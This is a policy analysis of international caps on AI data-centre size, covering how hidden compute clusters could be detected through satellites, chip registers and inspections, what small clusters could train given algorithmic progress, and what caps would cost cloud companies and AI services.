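Deliberately hiding a site makes it less likely to be detected at every size, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

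### Counting chips instead of buildings

Sales records provide a separate limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI's worldwide count has reached 20.2 million H100-equivalents, of which it assigns 15.7 million to named companies. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million belonging to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million belonging to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this 4.5 million, leaving roughly one million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

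The figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a million could represent far fewer physical chips. No one has traced the chips to their owners. Epoch AI instead divides Nvidia's sales among customers using Nvidia's revenue statements, analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending.

Most of the "other" chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that many belong to smaller cloud companies, the largest of which, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active data centres. Others belong to government-backed national projects, which accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

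However, the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. That is too few to make much difference globally, but enough to fill ten sites of 10,000 chips.

The limit also assumes that hidden chips come from the untraced group. Knowing who bought a chip doesn't show where it is now, and a company with millions of chips could keep some at an undeclared site. One million is therefore an estimate of how many chips have no known owner, and the number of hidden chips could be higher.

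The two methods still work better together. With chips like those at Colossus 2, a million H100-equivalents on one site would need about 850 MW, and satellites would be very likely to spot a site that large. The same chips could instead fill 100 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, and sites that small are at the edge of what satellites can find.

### What access adds

**Utility records** can reveal an ordinary-looking building that uses far more power than its appearance suggests. Most commercial buildings' demand varies through the day, while a data centre's stays nearly flat. At 10 MW, investigators would have to distinguish data centres from cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals, which is a manageable list. At 100 kW, a data centre is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers in the United States alone. Unlike satellite imagery, utility records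 also require the cooperation of the utility, and so usually of the government being checked.

**Inspections** remove most of the uncertainty about a known site. Inspectors can count the chips, read their model numbers and see how the owner has connected them. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also visit during construction and compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, where an owner could keep chips that put the site over a size cap. But inspectors can't visit an undeclared site until they find out where it is.

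**Chip registers** could provide that lead. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from the factory until someone destroys them. A small sample can be surprisingly effective. Suppose an owner has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1%, to another site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is:

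1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

The calculation assumes that the owner can't pass off one chip as another, so the chips would need identification that is hard to fake. It also covers only registered chips. Chips sold before an agreement would be registered only if their owners declared them, so the search for undeclared sites would matter most at the start. If inspectors tracked every new chip from then on, the number of undeclared chips could not grow.

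Owners may accept such a register more readily than other checks. Baker and colleagues point out that the location of chips is less sensitive than the models and code running on them.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", or sets of methods, for checking compliance. Each could eventually work by itself, so a country that used several would not depend on any one. They designed the layers mainly to check what thousands of chips are computing, but each could also support a cap on size.

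| Layer | What it could add for a size cap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips could refuse to work at an undeclared site | Current features are probably possible to hack |
| Taps on the network between chips | Evidence of undeclared work at a known site | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power and heat | Evidence that a site is computing more than its owner declared | Precise results may need a sensor for every chip |
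| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of undeclared sites or extra chips | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent answers about what a site contains | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Network taps and sensors can't find a hidden building, so Baker and colleagues combine them with chip tracking or with servers that block forbidden work. The three layers of verification that rely on people need little new technology and could start soon. The technical layers need much more research, and fixing the chips could be very expensive, since replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

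Relying on people who know about a project works better for large projects than for small ones. Google named 1,254 contributors to its first Gemini models, whereas very few people may know about a container with 100 chips.

Baker and colleagues rank satellite images and inspections of suspected sites below all six layers, as supplements that a determined state could get around. They are harsher than Koopmanschap and Barten, partly because the two groups want to verify different things. A satellite image can show that a campus is far too big, but not whether a company trained a forbidden model. Images therefore deserve more weight than Baker and colleagues give them when the rule being checked is a high cap on the size of declared sites.

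### Which ceilings need inspectors

One in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. If these errors are as often too high as too low, a site with an estimate of 1.4 times the ceiling is about 90% likely to exceed it, and a site with an estimate below 0.71 times the ceiling is about 90% likely to comply. The table shows the range in between for several ceilings, along with the prospects for finding a site that nobody has deliberately hidden.

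| Ceiling on IT power | Estimates that leave doubt | Finding an undeclared site over the ceiling | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 710–1,400 MW | Very likely | Images, plus records or a visit for sites near the ceiling |
| 100 MW | 71–140 MW | Likely | The same, for many more sites |
| 10 MW | 7–14 MW | Uncertain | Regular inspections, utility records and a chip register |
| 1 MW | 0.7–1.4 MW | Unlikely | A chip register, inspections and informants |

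Outside checks are enough to catch obvious violations of a ceiling of 100 MW or more, but not to settle close cases. New Carlisle, at an estimated 1,037 MW, could be above or below a 1 GW ceiling. An owner who knew the margin of error could exceed the limit by 20% or 30% without much risk of being caught, unless inspectors had a right to visit.

Enforcing a ceiling on computing speed would require inspectors or purchase records at almost any level the ceiling was set. Epoch AI's figures for large sites range from about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent to 5.3 at Zhangbei, so a site at a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents could need from 70 to 530 MW. After allowing for error in the power estimate, analysts couldn't tell whether a site between about 50 and 740 MW exceeded that ceiling unless they knew which chips it used.

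The prohibition in *A Narrow Path* applies at about 8.5 to 15 MW, right at the limit of what satellites can detect, and the 16-chip threshold of Scher and colleagues is far below that limit. A cap low enough to restrict a developer with many linked sites would be too low to enforce by satellite.

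## What could a small hidden cluster do?

In less than ten months, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations, more than Anthropic used to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. A cluster of 1,000 could repeat the training of a good 2025 model in about four months. Sixteen chips can train only small models, but they can run and modify much larger ones that developers have published.

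### A year of computing

The next table extends the earlier calculation of a site's yearly output to a 16-chip cluster and to 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit column again assumes 40% of peak speed, and the 8-bit column 50%, as Scher and colleagues do. The costs are based on their price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

| H100-equivalents | IT power with H100s | Cost of chips | FLOP per year, 16-bit | FLOP per year, 8-bit |
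|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kW | $0.5 million | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | $31 million | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | $310 million | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The table below shows how long each cluster would need to repeat some known training runs at the 16-bit rate. The 8-bit rate is about 2.5 times as fast. The figure for GPT-4 is an estimate by Epoch AI, and the figure for Alibaba's Qwen model comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the online forum LessWrong.

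| Model | Released | Training FLOP | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 18 months | 9 days | 21 hours |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 8 × 10^23 | 4 years | 23 days | 2 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 20 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 100 years | 19 months | 2 months |
| Most Claude models | 2026 | below 10^26 | up to 500 years | up to 8 years | up to 9.5 months |
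| Largest runs | late 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2,500 years | 40 years | 4 years |

The same amount of computing now produces a much better model than it did in 2020. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3, but it scores substantially higher on the knowledge test MMLU, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. So the 18 months of computing in the first row could produce a far more useful model than GPT-3.

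### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers usually keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that some of the models used far less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The 10^26 figure includes post-training, according to a LessWrong thread about the disclosure (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

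The statement makes a hidden site of 10,000 chips look considerably more dangerous. Such a site would need four years to reach the frontier, judging by the largest known training run. But some frontier models now seem to have used less computing than the site could do in ten months.

But in the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more than 10^26. He guesses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0, and thinks that methods developed since then could produce an equally good model with a third of that. These are guesses based on hardware and prices. If they are right, matching Fable 5.0 would take 1,000 chips about eight years at the 16-bit rate, and 10,000 chips would take less than ten months.

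A hidden team might also need more compute than Anthropic did. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and Anthropic has not published all its methods. Some of the smaller models may also have been trained with the help of larger ones. Nesov suspects that one recent Claude model was, and the compute spent on the larger model would not be counted in the smaller one's total.

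Anthropic once supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in nine and a half months.

### How fast the requirement falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that ability depends on training compute as follows:

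ability = k × ln(F) + b

F is the training FLOP, k is how much extra compute helps, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Three families of Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Using one Llama family at a time gives factors of 4, 5 or 20, and the full range is from 1 to 50. A later review by Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. Unlike most earlier estimates, Epoch AI's is meant to include post-training.

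The speed at which others can match an already demonstrated ability may matter more to a hidden project. *Catch up algorithmic progress* measured this by tracking the least training compute used to reach each test score between 2023 and 2025. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or almost 60-fold in a weighted average. The paper's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

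That method is sensitive to individual models. A critic noted that the results for different score levels ranged from almost no progress to a factor of more than 19,000. The critic also argued that newer models do well partly because developers tune them to the tests, and partly because they do more computing when they answer. Yet the author and the critic made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The author predicted that a year later some model would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the critic predicted 3 × 10^23. Sixteen H100s can do the author's predicted amount in a year at the 16-bit rate, and either predicted amount at the 8-bit rate.

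Algorithms may improve more slowly for small training runs. In tiny experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth as much compute as the design it replaced. At the scale its inventors used in 2017, it needed an estimated 1/91 as much, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The same research implies that algorithms improved only 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, which 16 chips can manage. That figure excludes gains from better data and post-training, and it is extrapolated from runs at least 100,000 times smaller.

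Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect barely inflates the rates that AI companies measure, because the companies probably compare models built a few months apart with similar amounts of compute. That reasoning does not apply to a 16-chip cluster, which produces a five-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP in a year. The sixfold rate is therefore more believable for a cluster of 10,000 chips than for one of 16.

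### How long a fixed line lasts

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor g each year, a cluster that delivers F operations a year can match a run of size C after:

t = ln(C / F) / ln(g)

The table applies this to a run of 10^26 FLOP in December 2026. It shows how long it would be before a one-year run on the cluster would be enough. The finished model would come a year after that. The slowest rate is the one Rahman assumed for a strict treaty.

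| Yearly fall in compute needed | 16 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 15 years | 5 years |
| 3-fold | 5.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 6-fold | 3.5 years | 14 months |
| 20-fold | 2.1 years | 8 months |

A cluster of 10,000 chips can start immediately, but for a run as large as the biggest of late 2025, it would have to wait nine months at the sixfold rate, or 3.4 years at the slowest rate. The estimated waits for 16 chips are probably too short, because such a small cluster lacks the memory to train a large model and may gain less from new methods.

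Scher and Thiergart describe the same trend at a rate of threefold a year, so a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. At sixfold a year, that reduction would take 15 months. Enforcing a treaty with an initial limit near 10 MW would then require finding 1 MW sites, which satellites are unlikely to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if the number of chips needed fell far enough, even secret chip factories would become feasible, although the factories would be easier to find than the clusters they supplied.

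The faster rates are a problem for any agreement that lets algorithms keep improving in public. One such proposal, Plan A, assumes governments will monitor every cluster large enough to exploit the new methods. backslashN argues that Kaplan's figures suggest unmonitored clusters could become dangerous much sooner than the plan expects. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need.

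### Models that already exist

The owner of a small cluster can download a large model instead of training one. Between January and May 2026, the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A single gaming graphics card costing about $2,500 can run models that match the frontier of six to twelve months earlier, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch AI analysis. Sixteen H100s can run Llama 3.1 405B without compressing it. No facility cap could be low enough to stop people from running downloaded models, and a treaty that banned new releases would not remove the copies they already have.

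**Adapting a model** also takes much less computing than creating one. *Catch up algorithmic progress* estimates that for most models released from 2023 to 2025, post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training. For a model like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a tenth would be 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or nine months on 16 chips at the 8-bit rate. The gains from post-training can be large. Three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, although they were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic used far more resources than 16 chips for the post-training, so these scores don't show what a small cluster could achieve.

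**Training on another model's outputs**, called distillation, saves compute because the stronger model has already done much of the learning. In an early example, researchers distilled Google's language model BERT into a copy that kept 97% of its ability and took 3% of its training compute. BERT was tiny by current standards, so the saving may differ for newer models. A copy is also unlikely to become much more capable than the original. If a treaty stopped new frontier models, distillation would help hidden projects catch up with the last legal models but would do little to help them go further. Companies could slow this catching up by restricting who may use their strongest models.

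**Narrow scientific models** can matter at even smaller scales. The revoked American order of 2023 required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. At the 16-bit rate, 16 H100s reach 10^23 operations in six months, 1,000 H100s in three days, and 10,000 in seven hours. The lower threshold was a precaution, and models above it aren't necessarily dangerous. But a cap on site size can't control such models, so governments worried about them would need rules aimed at the models or their training data.

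### What a hidden project would lack

The final training run is a small part of what a frontier developer spends. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At MIRI's price of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, half of that bill would pay for more than 40 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, Anthropic spends about as much in three days as the chips for a hidden 10,000-chip cluster would cost.

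Much of that money presumably pays for experiments, including ones that fail. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that companies with less compute find it harder to run experiments. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* asks whether the most important advances show their value only in large runs. If they do, a team with 16 chips could not find them by itself.

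This burden falls mainly on whoever makes a discovery. A hidden team copying a known result can skip most of the failed experiments, and the four-month lag of downloadable models suggests that followers with less compute can keep up fairly well. But those followers are companies with skilled staff and large clusters, and they can learn from the leading developers' continuing advances. Someone working in secret during a halt would have none of those advantages, unless a government supplied the people and the chips.

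Some kinds of harm may also require many copies of a model working at once. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations. At 10% of peak speed, 16 H100s would produce about 21,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly 400 copies writing 50 tokens per second each. Ten thousand chips could run about 270,000 copies, and all of Colossus 2 about 40 million. So 16 chips could not replace a large workforce or search through huge numbers of possible solutions, but 10,000 might do either.

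A ban on research could slow the fall in compute requirements. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress accounts for 60–80% of overall AI progress, and notes that it depends on labour and on compute for experiments. A treaty could restrict both. Nobody has tried such a ban, so Rahman's 1.5-fold rate is only an assumption. A ban could not erase methods that researchers already know. McCandlish expects algorithms to improve faster as AI does more of the research, which would make a small team's secret work more productive.

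The pace of research also determines how much time a stricter limit on chips gains. Lowering the limit tenfold, say from 1,000 chips to 100, gains 15 months if requirements fall sixfold a year and 5.7 years if they fall 1.5-fold a year.

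## What would a cap cost cloud companies and AI services?

Replacing a planned 1 GW campus with ten 100 MW sites would probably add less than 10% to the construction cost. Opening six months earlier or later would matter at least as much as all the extra land, equipment and staff. Applying the same ceiling to existing campuses would cost far more, because at least $220 billion worth of capacity is above it.

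### What companies do with large sites

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research and training budgets went to the final runs that produced released models.

| Company | Period | Spending on research and training compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
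| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the actual operations.

These figures exclude inference. Epoch AI estimates, based on press reports from late in the year, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. If final runs made up the same share of research spending at Anthropic as at the three companies above, they accounted for roughly 6–14% of its computing bill.

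Much of the world's AI computing doesn't belong to frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A flat cap on site size would therefore apply to a lot of computing unrelated to frontier training.

Most of that other work needs far fewer chips in one place. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that most clusters that specialist AI cloud companies were installing in 2024 had 2,048 GPUs or fewer. A cluster of 2,048 H100s needs about 3 MW, so a 100 MW cap would not affect it.

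### Where spreading inference gets harder

An operator can put copies of a finished model in different cities, but there are four complications, most of them small at 100 MW.

Very large models need many chips per copy. At one byte per parameter, the 21-trillion-parameter model in the earlier ten-site example would need 21 terabytes, the memory of about 110 B200s. Doubling the memory to leave room for users' tasks would take about 220 chips, which draw roughly half a megawatt. A 100 MW site could hold around 200 copies, so only a cap near 1 MW would interfere with serving the model.

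Long agent tasks are awkward to move between sites. A model keeps intermediate results for every token in memory as it works, about half a megabyte per token for Llama 3.1 405B. A task of 100,000 tokens builds up about 50 gigabytes, which would take four seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link. The operator can avoid the transfer by finishing each task where it started, but then it can't shift running tasks away from a busy site.

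Operators may need to duplicate shared storage. The investment firm Bernstein puts storage at 1–1.5% of a gigawatt site's cost, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost?* If each of ten smaller sites had to store everything the campus stored, storage would rise to 10–15% of that cost. This is an extreme case, since an operator would normally copy the models to every site but divide customers' data among them.

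The last difficulty is keeping chips busy. If demand at each of ten sites varies independently by 10% around its average, total demand varies by only 10% / √10, or 3.2%, so ten separate reserves would need about three times as much spare capacity as one shared reserve. Sending new requests to whichever site has free chips avoids most of this extra capacity. It doesn't help when demand peaks at all sites at once, and Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic meters use between 8am and 2pm Eastern time on weekdays. Idle chips at ten sites are also harder to combine for one large experiment.

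### Ten sites instead of one

A 1 GW site costs $38 billion in capital, as noted earlier, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its running costs at $0.9 billion a year.

Builders already work in units close to 100 MW. Informa Connect finds that new capacity arrives in steps of 100 to 200 MW even at flagship campuses. McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* explains that most developers repeat the same building across a campus and give each one its own backup systems, so they don't get the full savings of their size. Such a campus loses less from being split than one whose buildings share their systems.

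Tenants of a gigawatt campus do share some infrastructure. Uptime Institute (2026) lists fibre, substations and power generation among the things they can share.

**Land** makes up 7% of a new data centre's cost before chips, which ranges from $8.9 million to $23.3 million per MW, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Land for a gigawatt therefore costs $0.6–1.6 billion. Ten sites need more fences, roads and setbacks than one site with the same total capacity.

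Substations depend heavily on transformers, which Bernstein estimates at about 5% of the total cost, or $1.9 billion. Smaller sites need smaller transformers but more substations.

MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) quotes a McKinsey model in which generation and transmission cost $2.2–3.2 billion per gigawatt. This is on top of the $38 billion, which assumes grid power. Both layouts need the same amount of electricity, but a site with its own turbines also needs its own spare capacity.

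**Buildings** typically account for about 15% of capital cost, according to Analysys Mason (2026), or $5.7 billion here.

**Spare capacity** is mostly backup generators. McKinsey calculates that a gigawatt takes up to 290 of them, or 29 per 100 MW, so ten 100 MW sites would need the same total as one gigawatt site. Adding two spare generators at each of the ten sites would raise that total by 20, or 7%. Generators, turbines and backup power supplies make up about 10% of the total cost in Bernstein's figures.

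**Staff and security** have a large fixed part. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) notes that round-the-clock shifts set a minimum headcount, and that security costs depend on the number of guard posts, not on megawatts. If each site costs F a year to run plus v for each megawatt, the extra cost of ten sites is:

10 × (F + 100v) − (F + 1,000v) = 9F

KPMG estimates that running a 30 MW site costs between $7.1 million a year in Spain and $10.6 million in Britain, excluding electricity. F can't exceed that total, so the extra cost is at most $64–95 million a year. But KPMG studied ordinary cloud sites, and AI sites may need more specialists.

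The next table adds these up. No source compares the two layouts directly, so the percentages are deliberately high guesses. The fibre figure comes from the earlier calculation for training with large batches. The table converts staff costs into capital at 13% a year, the rate Epoch AI uses to spread a facility's cost over its lifetime.

| Item | One 1 GW campus | Assumed increase | Extra cost of ten sites |
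|---|---|---|---|
| Land | $0.6–1.6 billion | up to 20% | up to $0.3 billion |
| Transformers and substations | $1.9 billion | up to 20% | up to $0.4 billion |
| Generation | $2.2–3.2 billion | up to 15% | up to $0.5 billion |
| Buildings | $5.7 billion | up to 10% | up to $0.6 billion |
| Spare capacity | $3.8 billion | up to 7% | up to $0.3 billion |
| Fibre between sites | none | new | $0.3 billion |
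| Staff and security | part of $0.9 billion a year | up to $95 million a year | up to $0.7 billion |
| Total | | | up to $3.1 billion |

The total is about $3 billion, or 8% of $38 billion. It is about 5% of the site's yearly cost once the capital is spread over its lifetime. Small training batches would raise the fibre cost to $2.2 billion and the total to 13%. Sites that only run inference would need no dedicated fibre.

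Servers are the largest expense, but they add little to the difference in cost. Patel and Nishball found that the cost of clusters up to 2,048 GPUs rises in proportion to the number of GPUs. Bulk discounts depend on the size of the order, so a company equipping ten sites can still get them by ordering for all ten at once.

Economies of scale may still be larger than this model allows. Uptime Institute (2026) says that construction cost per megawatt varies significantly with facility size, though much of the saving it describes is between a small company's data centre and a large commercial one. Epoch AI's cost model gives an annual cost of $8.5 million per MW for a 1 GW site, while an older version gave $10.8 million per MW for a 100 MW site. The older figure is 27% higher, but the newer version also uses different servers and updated prices, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the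 difference is due to size.

### Waiting for power

Delays could cost more than everything in the table. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100 MW American site worth about $10 billion over its life. Revenue lost by opening late would reduce that value by $178 million for a three-month delay, $353 million for six months and $543 million for a year. For ten such sites, a six-month delay would cost $3.5 billion and a year's delay $5.4 billion. A one-year delay would reduce a site's value more than a doubling of electricity prices would. The model relies on assumed rental prices for chips, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust its trends more than its exact figures.

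The same sums become savings if smaller sites open sooner, as some probably would. The largest connections have the longest queues, with requests of 200 MW or more taking over 55 months. Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook* quotes two to four years for grid connections in core American markets. These figures come from different sources and don't isolate the effect of size, so the difference between them doesn't measure the time a smaller site would save. But developers can look for 100 MW of spare grid capacity in each of ten places, whereas very few places have a spare gigawatt. At Hyperion, finished buildings are waiting for gas plants.

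Smaller sites also reduce the demand for labour in any one town. Quartz (2026) reports that a single large campus may need 4,000 to 5,000 construction workers.

Developers would still have to wait for equipment and permits. Pad-mounted transformers, a small type, take 68 to 113 weeks to arrive and generators take 60 to 100, according to CRE Daily. Permits usually take 6 to 18 months in the United States, and a developer with ten applications is more likely to meet a hostile council than a developer with one. A treaty would also lead every large developer to seek 100 MW connections at the same time, which could create a new queue.

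A gigawatt campus can also be built quickly. Colossus 2 passed 1.2 GW within 21 months of land clearing, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues give about 24 months from approval to first operation for an ordinary 100 MW site. Builders who depend on the grid would get most of the advantage of small sites.

### Shrinking campuses that already exist

A rollback imposes a different kind of cost, because the owner has already paid for the capacity. The table multiplies the power above each ceiling at the 99 tracked sites by Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. About $26 billion of that figure is for servers and network equipment, which an owner could in principle move. The last column covers the rest, which has to stay behind.

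| Ceiling | Power above it | Cost of that capacity | Buildings, land and utility works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 0.28 GW | $11 billion | $3 billion |
| 100 MW | at least 5.8 GW | $220 billion | $70 billion |
| 10 MW | at least 14.7 GW | $560 billion | $176 billion |

Owners would keep some of the value of their buildings, since part of each campus could stay open under the cap and someone might use the rest for other computing. But chips lose value in storage. At the 24% annual charge for servers in Epoch AI's model, idle chips from 5.8 GW of capacity would cost their owners about $3 billion a month.

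Companies have also promised to spend far more than they have spent so far. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the largest American technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion. CRE Daily reports a North American pipeline of $2.3 trillion, of which $492 billion is under construction. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A site ceiling would not waste all of this money, because suppliers could deliver the same chips to smaller sites, but it could force the parties to renegotiate contracts tied to a particular campus.

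Lenders would share the losses. BCG describes a record $38 billion debt sale for two data centres linked to Oracle. At Hyperion, investors bought $27.3 billion of notes against an initial lease of only four years, according to the research wiki *AI Capex & Datacenters*. A 16-year guarantee on the site's remaining value protects the investors if Meta leaves early. The contract would determine whether such a guarantee pays out after a government orders the site to shrink.

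Exempting existing campuses would avoid nearly all of this. It would also give their owners something that no competitor could legally build.

### How builders have responded to existing limits

The Netherlands has come closest to a national size cap. The government froze new "hyperscale" data centres in February 2022, and a permanent rule took effect on 1 January 2024. Staatsblad (2023), the Dutch law gazette, defines a hyperscale data centre as one with more than 10 hectares of built floor area and a grid connection of 70 MW or more. The rule exempts a few locations in two northern municipalities, and Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch Data Center Market* notes that it doesn't apply to sites that already existed or had permission when it took effect. The 2022 decision also covered sites split into smaller data centres, counting several at one location as one if a single party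 owns and uses them as a whole (Staatscourant, 2022).

The Dutch rule covers only sites that exceed both limits, which makes it much weaker for AI because AI chips take up little floor space. At the density Koopmanschap and Barten use, 10 MW in 2,000 square metres, a building of 10 hectares could hold 500 MW. In 2026 the press accused a new data centre in Amsterdam of dodging the rule. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, that the site was outside the definition because its floor area was under 10 hectares, and that its building permit predated the rule. The case shows how builders could design around the limit, but it doesn't prove that this one did.

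Political opposition to Meta's 200 MW campus at Zeewolde, rather than a general limit on size, seems to have stopped the project. DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook parent Meta officially kills Zeewolde data center after pushback* reports that the town had approved the campus but the Dutch Senate held up the sale of some of the land. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence about the cost of a cap than it first appears.

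Singapore halted approvals for new data centres in 2019 and has allowed only limited additions since 2022. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* says that shortages of land and power in Singapore pushed growth into Johor, in neighbouring Malaysia. DayOne's Nusajaya site there now has 473 MW of IT power, equal to a third of the data centre capacity McKinsey counts in all of Singapore.

Around Dublin, the grid operator has offered very few new connections to data centres since the early 2020s, and some developers have sought gas supplies to generate their own electricity. In the United States, many towns and counties adopted temporary bans in 2025 and 2026. In August 2025, for example, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting new data centres for a year. American developers are also moving to cheaper areas with more power, although cost seems to explain that shift better than local bans do.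 CRE Daily expects spending in these "frontier" markets to rise from the $91 billion under construction to the $631 billion planned.

Companies have usually responded by building elsewhere, which a treaty covering all the main countries would prevent. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a worldwide ceiling would cost, but they suggest that any country outside the treaty could attract a lot of construction.

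### Who would gain and who would lose

Large cloud companies would lose their biggest campuses, but they are the best equipped to adapt. They already run many sites, and Patel and Nishball found that they can raise money more cheaply than their smaller rivals. Companies that have concentrated their chips in fewer places would have more to rearrange. These include SpaceXAI, with most of its capacity in Memphis, and Meta, with its plans for Hyperion. Some of their customers would be affected too, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

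Smaller cloud companies could gain from a 100 MW cap. It would not affect the clusters that most of them ran in 2024, and customers leaving the largest campuses would need computing capacity elsewhere. A 1 MW cap, however, would ban even a standard 2,048-GPU cluster.

The United States would lose more than any other country. It hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in May 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They also found that Europe's major publicly reported AI sites together seem to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Europe would lose little under a 100 MW ceiling, and its scattered sites would become more competitive. The United Arab Emirates would lose one of its main attractions, the ability to supply a very large campus quickly.

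### Exempting inference

An exemption for inference would let operators keep sites of any size if they used them only to run finished models. This is appealing because inference serves customers directly and isn't what the treaty drafts are mainly meant to stop.

For new sites with a 100 MW ceiling, though, the exemption is worth little. Operators can divide inference more cheaply than other work, so the exemption would save at most about $2.8 billion per gigawatt. It would not cover experiments, which take up much of a frontier developer's budget. Inspectors would also have to make sure that exempt sites never trained anything, which current interconnect limits can't guarantee. A flat ceiling would avoid that problem at a modest cost.

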